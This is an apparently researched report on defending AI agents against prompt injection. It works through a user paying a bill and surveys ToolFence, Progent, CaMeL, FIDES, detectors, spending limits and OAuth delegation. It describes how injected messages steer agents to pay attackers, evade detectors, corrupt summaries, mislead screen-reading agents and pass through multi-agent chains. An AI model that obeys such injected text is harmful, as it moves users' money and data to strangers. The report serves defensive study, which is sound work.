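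For Ana's bill, the blueprint could permit one payment, with the payee and amount taken from the bill that the message search returned. Ordinary code would then check the proposed payment against the bill and reject a payment to an account from another message. The rule for the payee has to be precise, because if it named the whole search result as the source, any message in that result could supply the account.

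When the agent needs a step that the blueprint lacks, another model reviews the proposed step and may add an entry for it. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence cut the attack success rate from 21.2 percent to zero. When there was no attack, the agent completed 64.3 percent of tasks, down from 66.3 percent. Tasks took 1.63 times as long in a timed subset of 200 cases.

Li and colleagues also tested a simpler defense that chooses tools for each task but ignores their arguments. It stopped most attacks in this benchmark, cutting them to 1.5 percent. But task success fell to 48.3 percent, a loss of more than a quarter of the tasks the agent could otherwise complete. The remaining attacks more often used a permitted tool with a different argument.

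Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, lets the policy change as the agent learns more. Its policies consist of rules that allow or forbid a tool under certain conditions. Forbidding rules take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. In simplified form, the first policy for Ana's errand might be:

```
allow search_messages when sender == "electricity company"
```

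After the agent has read the bill, a model proposes an addition:

```
allow pay when payee == "electricity company" and amount == 84.20
```

Progent then uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare the two policies. Write A(P) for all the calls that policy P allows. If the new policy P′ satisfies

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

it allows nothing new, and Progent adopts it automatically. Otherwise, it counts as an expansion and needs approval. The payment rule is an expansion, so Ana would have to approve it. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6 percent of updates were expansions.

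On AgentDojo, Progent cut successful attacks from 39.9 percent to 1.0 percent with little change in task success. But in this test the software automatically approved every expansion of permissions, to imitate a careless user. The solver could therefore identify an expansion but not prevent it, so the 1.0 percent depended on the policy-writing model, GPT-4o, not following the injected instructions. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the attack success rate fell to zero. Shi and colleagues assumed that this person was security-conscious and would reject any malicious payee, but Ana could not guarantee that she would catch every one.

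| System | Who writes the policy | Successful attacks on AgentDojo | Task success without attacks | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | Software, from the service's scopes and the agent's plan; the user approves | Not measured | Not measured | 1–6% more time |
| ToolFence | A model that sees the request and trusted tool descriptions; another model reviews missing steps | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% | 1.63 times as long |
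| Progent | A model that sees the request and, later, tool results | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change | One or two extra model calls after each tool call |

The attack success rates for ToolFence and Progent aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used different models and attacks. ToolFence also didn't keep the rate at zero on AgentLAB, a harder benchmark that spreads an attack over many steps and records. With ToolFence, 29.4 percent of attacks still succeeded with Qwen3-max and 38.3 percent with Llama 3.3, compared with 76.3 and 82.1 percent without it.

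### The payee is not in the request

Ana said "pay my electricity bill" without naming an account or an amount, because the agent was supposed to find them. A policy based only on her words must either leave both open or specify where to look for them. A policy that specifies the account and amount must come from someone who already knew them or from a model that has read the bill. If it comes from the model, whoever wrote the bill has influenced the policy.

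This is a problem for every system described above. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent because people make mistakes when they write policies by hand and because updates written by a model open new weaknesses. It recommends having a separate model review updates in isolation. ToolFence has such a reviewer, but Li and colleagues found that an attack spread over several records could get it to approve a harmful step by making the step look necessary for the task.

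Models also make mistakes without any attacker. When Zhu and colleagues asked models to choose the smallest sufficient scopes, leading commercial models of 2025 succeeded 70 to 83 percent of the time. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites another study in which frontier models both left out permissions a task needed and granted sensitive ones it didn't. Asking a model that makes both kinds of mistake to be stricter would block more legitimate work, and the model would still grant some permissions it shouldn't.

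Freezing the policy before the agent reads anything is safer but makes the agent much less useful. When Li and colleagues removed ToolFence's reviewer in tests with Llama 3.3 on another benchmark, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3 to 35.8 percent, lower than with no defense at all, and the attack rate hardly changed. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) gave agents two tasks in a row with Progent. The agents completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions when the policy stayed fixed after the first request, and in 41 of 60 when each request got a new policy.

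Fei and colleagues also proved a limit on what any policy writer can achieve by reading text alone. Let p(L) be the probability that it authorizes the account in a legitimate bill, and p(A) the probability that it authorizes the account in an attacker's imitation. Then:

p(L) − p(A) ≤ TV

TV is the total variation distance, a measure of how well anyone could tell the two kinds of text apart. It ranges from 0, when they are indistinguishable, to 1, when they are always distinguishable. If TV is 0.1 and the policy writer accepts 95 percent of genuine bills, it must accept at least 85 percent of forgeries. Perfect forgeries have a TV of 0, so the policy writer accepts them exactly as often as genuine bills. A better model can't beat this limit, because the text doesn't contain the information it would need.

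The limit doesn't apply to software that can check where the text came from. Ana's platform can identify which account sent the bill, and may have verified that the account belongs to the electricity company. It could allow payments to the company's registered bank account regardless of what the message says. An all-in-one platform is better placed to do this than a separate assistant that receives only the message text.

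Even then, Ana could supply the wrong payee herself. In another test of ToolFence, five unauthorized proposals got past its full set of checks. All five came from a single task, in which the user's own request listed the attacker's account as a new landlord's.

### Forty payments under the limit

Suppose Ana lets her agent order from any shop, with a limit of $100 per payment. An attacker who runs a shop gets the agent to place 40 orders of $95. Each order is under the limit, so they all go through and Ana loses $3,800.

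The platform can prevent this by keeping a running total and allowing a payment only if:

already spent + reserved for payments in progress + this payment ≤ limit

With a limit of $150, the first order passes, but the software refuses the second because it would bring the total to $190. Reserved money has to count toward the limit. Otherwise, two orders sent at the same moment would both pass because no money had been spent yet. ToolFence's budgets limit the number of uses instead of the sum, and it reserves a use before the call runs. A budget of one use would have limited Ana's loss to $95.

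In Li and colleagues' tests of these limits, 89.29 percent of unauthorized banking calls got through when the software checked only the tool. Checking the source of the arguments reduced that share to 84.52 percent, checking the stage of the task to 45.24 percent, and adding use budgets to 5.95 percent. The researchers added many repeated and badly timed calls to the test set, which partly explains the large effects of the last two checks. The results still show that source checks alone can't stop a correct payment from going out twice.

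A running total works only if it covers every way the agent can spend money. If wallet transfers, shop orders and gift cards each have their own $150 limit, the agent can spend $450. A daily limit of $150 would also let the agent spend $95 every day, or $2,850 over 30 days. The platform therefore needs one limit for the whole errand, shared by every tool and agent working on it.

Many harmful combinations involve no quantity to add up, as when the agent copies the diagnosis of Ana's sister into a grocery order. ToolFence's budgets also don't apply to reading. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for such combinations before deployment by analyzing how permissions held by different agents in a company might combine. This can show which combinations need an approval step or a redesign, but not which ones will cause harm. Data labels, covered in the next section, follow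 the text itself.

An agent can also keep a permission longer than it needs it. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call from maintaining least privilege over an agent's whole life. An agent that needs to pay once at noon but keeps its payment permission until midnight may pass every check, but for twelve hours it has more authority than its task needs. In their survey of agent authorization, Surapani and colleagues listed enforcement while the agent runs and limits on combined effects as the main unsolved problems.

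### When a summary replaces the request

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation approaches that limit, the software running the agent usually asks a model to summarize the earlier part and continues from the summary. This process, called compaction, can change what the agent is allowed to do.

Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Every time, the software inserted the summary of the earlier conversation as though the user had written it. A system like Progent infers what the user wants from the latest user message, so after a compaction it would take its instructions from the summary. That summary may include text from documents and strangers' messages, without the labels showing who wrote it.

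In one experiment, a user told the agent the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice, which came from an attacker, gave a different account number as ordinary information. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. When a model wrote Progent's policy from the summary, the policy allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91 percent). With a stronger model writing the policy, the rate fell to 59 percent. When either model wrote the policy from the user's own messages, it never allowed the payment.

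The summarizing models usually flagged injected instructions as suspicious, and the policies then seldom included the attacker's account. The models rarely flagged an account number presented as plain data, because genuine notices contain account numbers too. This is expected, given the limit on text-only policies.

Leaving the attacker's account out of the summary didn't always help. Of 410 banking policies written from summaries that omitted it, 78 still allowed a payment to it because they didn't restrict the payee. If an agent with such a policy read the attacker's text again, it could find the account and pay it. In 80 reruns using policies with this kind of gap, the agent paid the attacker 26 times.

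Progent's own integrations write the initial policy once per session, so a summary can't replace the request that the policy was based on. Fei and colleagues changed this because the fixed policy blocked many later tasks. They also found that Progent's ordinary updates, which use tool results, added a payment to the attacker's account in 8 of 80 sessions before any compaction. In these runs, the software applied updates without human approval.

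They solve this by giving the agent and the policy writer different texts. The agent reads the summary, while the policy writer receives only the user's own messages, word for word. When each message arrives, the software attaches a cryptographic code much like the signatures in a macaroon. After a compaction, it checks that all the messages are present, unaltered and in their original order. If Ana cancels a payment, nobody can drop her cancellation from the list unnoticed. If a check fails, the agent gets no permissions for that request.

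No attack succeeded in 40 attacked sessions when the agent read the summary and the policy writer read the authenticated messages. The check took less than half a millisecond per request. Fei and colleagues ran it on replayed benchmark sessions, so it has not yet been tested in a working product. OpenAI had already made a simpler change. Since 15 October 2026, the model that reviews Codex's actions has treated summaries as the assistant's words instead of the user's. In Fei and colleagues' version of this rule, old messages could still pass as new if they came back through a file the agent could write to.

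Authenticated messages protect the landlord's account because Ana had stated it. They wouldn't protect the electricity payment, since she never said whom to pay, so the platform would still have to authenticate the company that sent the bill.

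## Can a system stop injected text from choosing what the agent does?

A per-call check blocks a bad payment after the model has proposed it. Developers have also tried to keep injected text from influencing the proposal. Some train the model to ignore instructions from strangers. Others restructure the software so the model choosing the actions never reads what strangers wrote.

### Training models to resist

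Training has made injection much harder, but attacks on agents that read other people's text still succeed too often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's figures from August 2026. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, succeeded about 0.05 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect attacks, the kind Ana's agent faces, arrive in emails, web pages or tool results. They succeeded 3.77 percent of the time against Sol, 3.32 percent against a related model, Terra, and 2.94 percent against another, Luna.

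Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan's results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, show why a rate per attempt can mislead. A single strong attack worked 4.7 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Attackers with ten attempts succeeded 33.6 percent of the time, and those with 100 attempts succeeded 63 percent of the time. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance, the probability of at least one success in 100 would be:

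1 − (1 − 0.047)^100 ≈ 0.99

The measured figure of 63 percent is lower, which suggests that some situations in the benchmark are hard to attack no matter how many times the attacker tries. It is still far too high for an agent with access to a wallet.

The success of an injection attack depends as much on the setting as on the number of attempts, so a good result in one product is weak evidence about another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8 percent of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6 percent of the time, or 57.1 percent with extra safeguards.

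OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells customers to assume that whatever an agent reads is untrusted, and to prevent that content from authorizing consequential actions by itself. OpenAI doesn't advise them to rely on the model to resist injected text.

### What adaptive attackers did to detectors

Another common defense is a detector, a separate program or model that screens text for injections before the agent reads it. An attacker then has to deceive both the detector and the agent. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) notes that this makes attacks harder but can't guarantee protection.

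Detectors can also interfere with legitimate tasks. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) tested one with the small model GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated services. The detector cut the attack success rate from 15.79 to 3.94 percent, but task success without any attack fell from 72.46 to 44.20 percent.

Even the lower attack rate applies only to attacks written in advance. An adaptive attacker sees which attempts fail and revises them, and a detector trained on old attacks may not recognize the new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Milad Nasr and colleagues, 2025) reported that stronger, adaptive attacks bypassed published defenses against prompt injection. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) cites that work when it calls pattern-recognition defenses fragile. It mentions one defense that learned from examples and failed on new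 attacks, and another that used a language model as an auditor, which was open to the same kind of manipulation as the agent.

Some vendors advertise that their products catch 95 percent of attacks. Simon Willison considers 95 percent a failing grade in web security, where attackers can keep looking for the other 5 percent.

### Rules about combinations of access

If a model might obey instructions in a stranger's text, a platform can limit what else that model can reach. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three kinds of access that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, because the agent then has no instruction to steal, no private data to take, or no way to send the data to the attacker.

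Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from theft of data to harmful actions. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It changes something or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should act only with a person's approval or another reliable check. The wider wording of Meta's rule matters to Ana because a stranger can take her money without learning anything private. Willison's rule doesn't cover that attack, but Meta's does because the wallet is a sensitive system and a payment changes something.

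An all-in-one platform's agent has all three properties by default. Ana's inbox alone gives it both A and B, because the inbox holds messages from strangers and from her sister. Messaging and payments each give it C. Willison was mainly worried about people who connect tools from different makers, since none of those makers can protect them from the combination. On an all-in-one platform, the operator has combined the tools before Ana chooses anything, and can also separate them.

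| Property removed | How Ana's platform could do it | What she would lose |
|---|---|---|
| A | Let the agent read only messages from senders it has reason to trust | Help with bills from anyone else |
| B | Give the agent no access to her inbox or wallet | The whole errand |
| C | Let the agent find the bill, but not pay it without her approval | Payment while she is busy |

An agent may also change its combination partway through a session, as long as it can't complete the chain from untrusted text to private data to an outside effect. For example, Ana's agent could compare electricity prices on the open web, permanently lose its ability to send anything, and then open her bills.

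Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. An agent with only two properties can still make mistakes or have more access than it needs, and a person may approve a request without reading it. Meta's support assistant, announced about five months later, had all three properties. As a result, the address check was the only protection for Instagram accounts without a second factor, and it failed.

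### Six restricted designs

The two rules remove access from the whole agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues instead divide the agent's work so that one part can read untrusted text while another keeps access to tools. Under their principle, untrusted input that an agent has read must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to meet this standard, so they describe six designs that give up some flexibility.

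| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice, but only if it is in the user's own request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer | Get its own document wrongly included |
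| Dual LLM | One model plans and handles results only by name, while another reads them without tools | Change the value behind a name |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Change the values the program handles |
| Context minimization | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the step that comes before the removal |

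Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023. The best-known design derived from it is CaMeL, a code-then-execute system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL has two models, an interpreter and a set of policies. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how they work together:

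1. The planner, a language model, receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python that sets out the whole task. It never sees what the tools return.
2. The reader, which may be another copy of the same model, receives untrusted text and a question. It returns an answer in a form the program has specified, such as an email address. It has no tools.
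3. The interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. It makes the tool calls, sends text to the reader and stores the results in variables.
4. The interpreter attaches a provenance label to every value. The label records the value's sources and who may read it, and a value computed from others takes on their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the arguments and their labels. It allows or refuses the call and gives a reason.

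Debenedetti and colleagues call the labels "capabilities", but they aren't capabilities in Hardy's sense, because holding a labeled value doesn't give a program any right to act.

A stranger's text can still mislead the reader, but the worst the reader can do is return a false value, because it can't call tools or send messages to the planner. The planner has also finished its work by then. This protection, called control-flow integrity, lets untrusted data affect which of the program's existing branches the interpreter follows but prevents it from adding new steps.

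### Ana's bill in CaMeL

When Ana asks CaMeL to pay her electricity bill, the planner might write this program, shown in simplified form:

```
messages = search_messages("electricity bill")
bill = reader("Find the latest bill", messages,
              fields = [payee, amount])
pay(bill.payee, bill.amount)
```

The planner wrote all three steps without seeing a single message, but two of the most important values will come from her inbox.

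| Part of the program | Where it comes from | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| The three steps and their order | The planner, working from Ana's request | Yes |
| The search words "electricity bill" | The planner, working from Ana's request | Yes |
| `messages` | Everyone whose message matched the search | No |
| `bill.payee` | The reader, working from those messages | No |
| `bill.amount` | The reader, working from those messages | No |

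If one of the messages tells the agent to send Ana's contact list to a stranger, the instruction has no effect because the program has no step that sends contacts. But if a stranger's message imitates a bill and gives the stranger's own account number, the reader may return that number, and the program will then pay that account as planned. Control-flow integrity doesn't prevent this, and only a policy can stop the payment.

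Nikolaou and colleagues give a rule that would do so:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every step of every possible run", and a tainted value is one that untrusted data has influenced. Under this rule, the agent may never send money if an untrusted source affected the recipient or the amount. This blocks the payment the stranger wants, but it also blocks paying the electricity bill, because the bill is also a message from an outsider.

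Ana's platform can get around this because it knows which account sent each message and whom she has paid before. With suitable tools, the planner could write a safer program:

```
company = saved_payee("electricity")
messages = messages_from(company.account)
amount = reader("Find the amount due", messages,
                type = number)
pay(company.bank_account, amount)
```

The account number now comes from Ana's saved payees, so it is trusted. The amount still comes from a message, but its label lists the electricity company as the only outside source. The platform's policy could allow a payment when the payee is on Ana's list and the amount comes only from that payee, and ask her in every other case, including the first bill from a new company. The policy would still need a spending limit, since the reader might misread $84.20 as $8,420.

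The labels would also have stopped the grocery order into which an agent copied the diagnosis of Ana's sister. The sister's message is labeled so that only she and Ana may read it, and anything the agent derives from it carries the same restriction. The shop isn't a permitted reader, so the interpreter would block the order.

### What the separation costs

CaMeL stops nearly every attack on the usual benchmarks, but it also blocks much legitimate work. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* compared it with an undefended agent on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose tasks depend more on what the agent finds while working.

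| Model and benchmark | Tasks completed without attacks, undefended → CaMeL | Successful attacks, undefended → CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | 72.5% → 40.9% | 15.79% → 0.11% |
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDyn | 65.0% → 25.3% | 16.07% → 0.12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDojo | 87.7% → 71.7% | 33.28% → 0.28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDyn | 79.0% → 49.4% | 30.91% → 0.21% |

These figures probably understate how well CaMeL would work with a current model, because both models tested are small and old and the researchers were testing a rival defense. Even so, CaMeL sometimes helped with the user's own task. Under AgentDojo's attacks, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite completed 77.9 percent of tasks with CaMeL and 57.4 percent without it.

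CaMeL lowers task success less when the planner is a stronger model. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, with several agents working together. Putting each agent under CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. A CaMeL planner has to write code for results it has never seen, which is harder than looking at a result and deciding what to do next. To make this possible, the researchers had to add a description of what every tool returns.

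### FIDES and the size of an answer

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, Microsoft's design. While CaMeL's planner writes a complete program before seeing any tool results, the planner in FIDES chooses one tool call at a time and may see the results of earlier calls, provided they don't make the conversation less trusted or more confidential.

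FIDES can label each piece of data with the people who could have written it and the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, x and y, the software combines their labels:

writers(x, y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose the electricity company wrote a bill that only it and Ana may read, and Ana's sister wrote a message that only she and Ana may read. A summary of both has two possible writers, the company and the sister, but only Ana may read it.

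If a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation's, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents. It can also have a separate model, which has no tools, answer a question about the contents, and the software forces the answer into a fixed form.

The answer's label includes that form because it limits how much an attacker can convey. A "yes" or "no" carries one bit. A policy could let an untrusted yes-or-no answer influence a payment but forbid untrusted free text from doing so. If Ana has eight saved payees and the model must pick one, a stranger who controls the answer controls three bits. The stranger could send her money to the gas company instead of the electricity company, but couldn't introduce a new account.

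FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it enforced suitable policies. Without them, some attacks worked against every planner that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES. Under the policies, FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16 percent more with OpenAI's o1. A basic planner does badly under the policies because it puts every tool result into its conversation, so after it has read one untrusted email, the software must treat its later proposals as untrusted too. FIDES's extra machinery lowered task success by 6.3 percent when the policies were switched off.

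FIDES controls where data goes, but an observer may still learn something from which calls the agent makes. If the agent buys gluten-free bread only because the sister's message mentions celiac disease, the shop can guess the diagnosis without receiving the message. Costa and colleagues chose not to prevent this because doing so would let the agent do almost nothing visible after reading private data.

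### Agents that operate a screen

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that work by clicking. Such an agent has to look at the screen before it can decide where to click, which CaMeL seems to forbid, but they found that screens are predictable enough for the planner to prepare for most of what might appear. Their version, CaMeL-NOVA, writes a program with branches for different possibilities, such as a sign-in page opening. While the program runs, a vision model looks at the screen, a separate check compares its output with what the planner predicted, and the interpreter takes the matching branch.

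These programs are much longer than those for ordinary tools, averaging 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 on AgentDojo. Of 109 computer tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, the protected version completed 31 with one plan per task, and 62 (57 percent) when a success by any of five plans counted. The higher figure applies only if somebody can tell which of the five plans will work.

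A variant based on FIDES did about as well but used far more tokens, because it called the planner again at every step. It used 29.6 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, while CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many.

Foerster and colleagues also demonstrated an attack they call branch steering, which CaMeL's guarantee doesn't cover. Part of a web page misleads the vision model about what is on the screen, so the interpreter follows a branch that was already in the program but is wrong for the situation. In their tests, this took the agent to a website the attacker chose. The attacker used the agent's authority to click, and nothing reliably checked the vision model's report. The researchers added two checks, one against the page's underlying code and one by a second model, but were able to bypass both.

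Screen agents are also hard to protect with policies. A policy can check the payee and amount in a call to `pay`, but a click gives it only a position on the screen. The same click could close a notice on one page and send money on another. This is another reason for platforms to have agents call functions instead of pressing buttons in a mini-program.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL treats the user's request as fully trusted. In a group of agents, the "user" of one agent may be another agent, whose request may contain text from a stranger. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent obtained job applicants' details from a database agent, summarized them and told a third agent to send the summary to a colleague. Although CaMeL protected all three agents, text planted in the database caused the third agent to also send the applicants' details to an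 outsider.

The coordinator had correctly labeled the summary as untrusted, but then placed it inside the sentence that told the third agent what to do. The third agent's planner treated the whole sentence as its user's request. This let the outsider use that agent's authority to send email, and nothing checked whether part of the agent's instructions had come from a tool. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this weakness if even one of its tools returns untrusted data.

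Multi-CaMeL gives agents two separate channels, one for instructions, which may not depend on any tool's output, and one for data. The data is passed in named variables with the labels intact, and the receiving planner can't see the contents. For example, the coordinator would write "send the attached content to the attached recipient" and supply the content and recipient through the data channel.

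On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time on average across five models with no defense, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0 percent with multi-CaMeL. The rate for GPT-5.5 was zero even without a defense. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding too much from that result, because stronger attacks that adapt to the target have succeeded against every leading model tested on a large scale.

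All-in-one platforms will need this kind of separation if they let users' assistants talk to each other, a feature WeChat has been testing. When a friend's assistant proposes a restaurant, Ana's assistant should receive the proposal as data. If her assistant treats it as an instruction, anyone who can influence the friend's assistant may be able to direct hers.

### False content that leaves the plan alone

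CaMeL can run a program correctly and still give Ana a false answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails a user's schedule to the user's boss. Hostile text in the calendar can't add a recipient, but it can change the schedule that the boss receives.

This can undermine even the safer version of Ana's payment. Suppose she asks for a summary of her messages, and one of them falsely states that the electricity company has a new bank account. The agent reports what the message said without making any forbidden call. FIDES, for example, treats a reply to the user as harmless by default. Ana then updates her saved payees herself, which puts the stranger's account on the trusted list, so next month's payment will satisfy every policy. A platform could reduce this danger by using the labels to show Ana who sent each statement in the summary.

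### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls completes it whatever the data contains. "Send my three latest emails to Maria" is data-independent. "Do whatever is on my to-do list today" is not, because the tools it requires depend on the entries in the list. A planner that never sees the list can only prepare for entries it predicts.

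*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* proposes SARA, a compromise between letting untrusted text select the tools and leaving the task undone. The agent may read anything and plan freely, but before it takes an action with real effects, SARA checks whether the text the agent read has filled in a detail of the user's request or added something new. If Ana asks her agent to find a report and send it to a colleague, a search result can supply the name of the file but can't add another recipient.

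SARA reduced task completion much less than CaMeL did in the same tests. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn and no attacks, the undefended agent completed 65.0 percent of tasks, compared with 56.0 percent under SARA and 25.3 percent under CaMeL. Attacks succeeded 0.17 percent of the time against SARA and 0.12 percent against CaMeL. But SARA relies on language models to judge what the user authorized, so its low attack rate in these tests isn't guaranteed to hold elsewhere. An attacker who studied those judgments might do better, as happened with detectors.

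### Labels that spread

Labels only become more restrictive as an agent combines data. If Ana's agent summarizes a week of messages from 40 people, the summary has 40 possible writers and probably one permitted reader, Ana. The agent can show it to her, but under strict policies it can't send any part of it to anyone else or use any part of it to make a payment. The restriction applies even to a sentence that came entirely from the electricity company, because the software can't determine which messages influenced which words of the summary.

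Designers can slow the spread by giving the reader less at a time, as the safer version of Ana's program does when it fetches only one company's messages. Costa and colleagues also describe research in which software works out which inputs mattered to an answer, then has the model answer again from those alone, so the new answer needs only their labels. Each measure requires either a planner that foresees the problem or extra model calls.

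### Who writes the policies

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their tests without data policies, because they would have had to choose arbitrarily among many possible ones. Foerster and colleagues also left policies out. The good results in both papers therefore come from protecting the plan, and neither paper measures how much work a realistic set of policies would block. The results also don't show that Ana's money would be safe, because without a policy on payees, CaMeL would carry out her original program and pay whichever account the reader returned.

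CaMeLoT makes policies somewhat easier to use by checking them before the program runs. It translates the planner's program into a map of every path the program could take, then uses a model checker, a tool that searches such maps exhaustively, to look for a path that breaks a rule. A rule for Ana might require that no payment happen until she has confirmed the payee:

A[¬pay U confirm]

This means that on every path, the program makes no payment before a confirmation. If the checker finds a path that breaks the rule, it returns that path to the planner, which can revise the program before the agent calls any tool. The map simplifies loops, so the checker sometimes rejects a safe program. Some rules depend on values not known in advance, such as who may read a particular message, so CaMeL still has to check those rules while the program runs.

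CaMeLoT can also use a language model to turn a user's request into rules of this kind. That saves work, but the checker only establishes that the program follows the rule, which may not be what the user meant. For each function an agent can call, somebody still has to decide which arguments must come from a trusted source and who may see the rest. A bank with a dozen functions could do this by hand. WeChat would probably have to rely on the developers of its mini-programs, who know best what their functions do but also benefit when the agent can call those functions freely.

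## How can an agent be allowed to pay and to act in someone's name?

The defenses described so far work on the agent's side of a transaction. The wallet and the electricity company see only a request with a credential attached, and must use it to decide whether Ana's agent may act for her. They need to know who is asking, on whose behalf, and what that person agreed to.

### Acting as Ana or for Ana

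An agent that impersonates Ana uses a token that identifies only her, so a service can't tell the agent's requests from hers. If the agent acts as her delegate instead, its token identifies both of them. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, lets a program get either kind of token by exchanging one it already has.

Suppose Ana has signed in to her platform and its agent needs to use a separate wallet service. The agent sends the platform's authorization server a request like this, in simplified form:

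```
subject_token = Ana's token
actor_token   = the agent's own token
audience      = wallet
scope         = payments
```

If the server's policy allows the exchange, it issues a new token:

```
sub   = Ana
act   = { sub = Ana's bill agent }
aud   = wallet
scope = payments
exp   = 6:05 p.m.
```

The `sub` field identifies the person whose rights the token carries, `act` identifies the party using them, and `aud` identifies the service that should accept the token. Descope's vendor guide *OAuth Token Exchange* explains that a request without an actor token produces impersonation, because the server has no agent identity to include. Ana's original token can also contain a `may_act` claim, which lists who may exchange it.

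With a delegate's token, the wallet can give the agent a lower limit than Ana has, and its records show which payments she made herself. She can also cut off the agent without signing herself out. If the agent hands the job to a helper, the next token can list both, but under the standard, services are to base their decisions on the current actor and treat earlier ones as information only.

Naming the agent in the token doesn't establish who chose the payment. If a stranger's message leads Ana's agent to pay the wrong account, the token will still correctly name Ana and her agent. Naming the agent also doesn't narrow the "payments" scope.

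Several recent proposals adapt OAuth to agents, but they are Internet-Drafts, working documents that lapse after six months unless renewed. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that existing standards have no consistent way to describe a delegate across different kinds of token. Kumar (2026), in *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization*, proposes identifying each instance of an agent, tying its token to one service and one holder, and using token exchange to narrow its authority. The IETF's *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, a draft with authors from Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, adds evidence of the user's consent and delegation through several agents. An earlier draft, *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025), expired in February 2026.

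### One approval, several clients

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. An MCP server provides the tools, and the agent's software connects to it as a client. MCP's *Security Best Practices* warns that a server that connects many clients to another company's service can become a confused deputy.

Suppose such a server connects several agents to Ana's calendar company and uses the same identity for all of them. When Ana connects her dentist-booking agent, the calendar company asks for her consent and records that she approved the server. If an attacker's client later registers with the same server, the calendar company may recognize the server and skip the consent page. The attacker can then get access to Ana's calendar using the approval she gave for her dentist-booking agent.

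The server does not check whether Ana approved this particular client. The guidance requires it to keep a list of the clients each user has approved and to check that list before contacting the other company. The server's own consent page must name the client, the access it requests and the address that will receive the token. The protocol's July 2026 version deprecates the automatic registration that makes the attack possible, but some servers still support it.

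The guidance also forbids "token passthrough", in which a server accepts a token issued for another service and forwards it. The receiving company might assume that the server had checked the token, and its records might name the wrong party. With token exchange, the server could instead get a new token meant for the receiving company that names the server as the actor.

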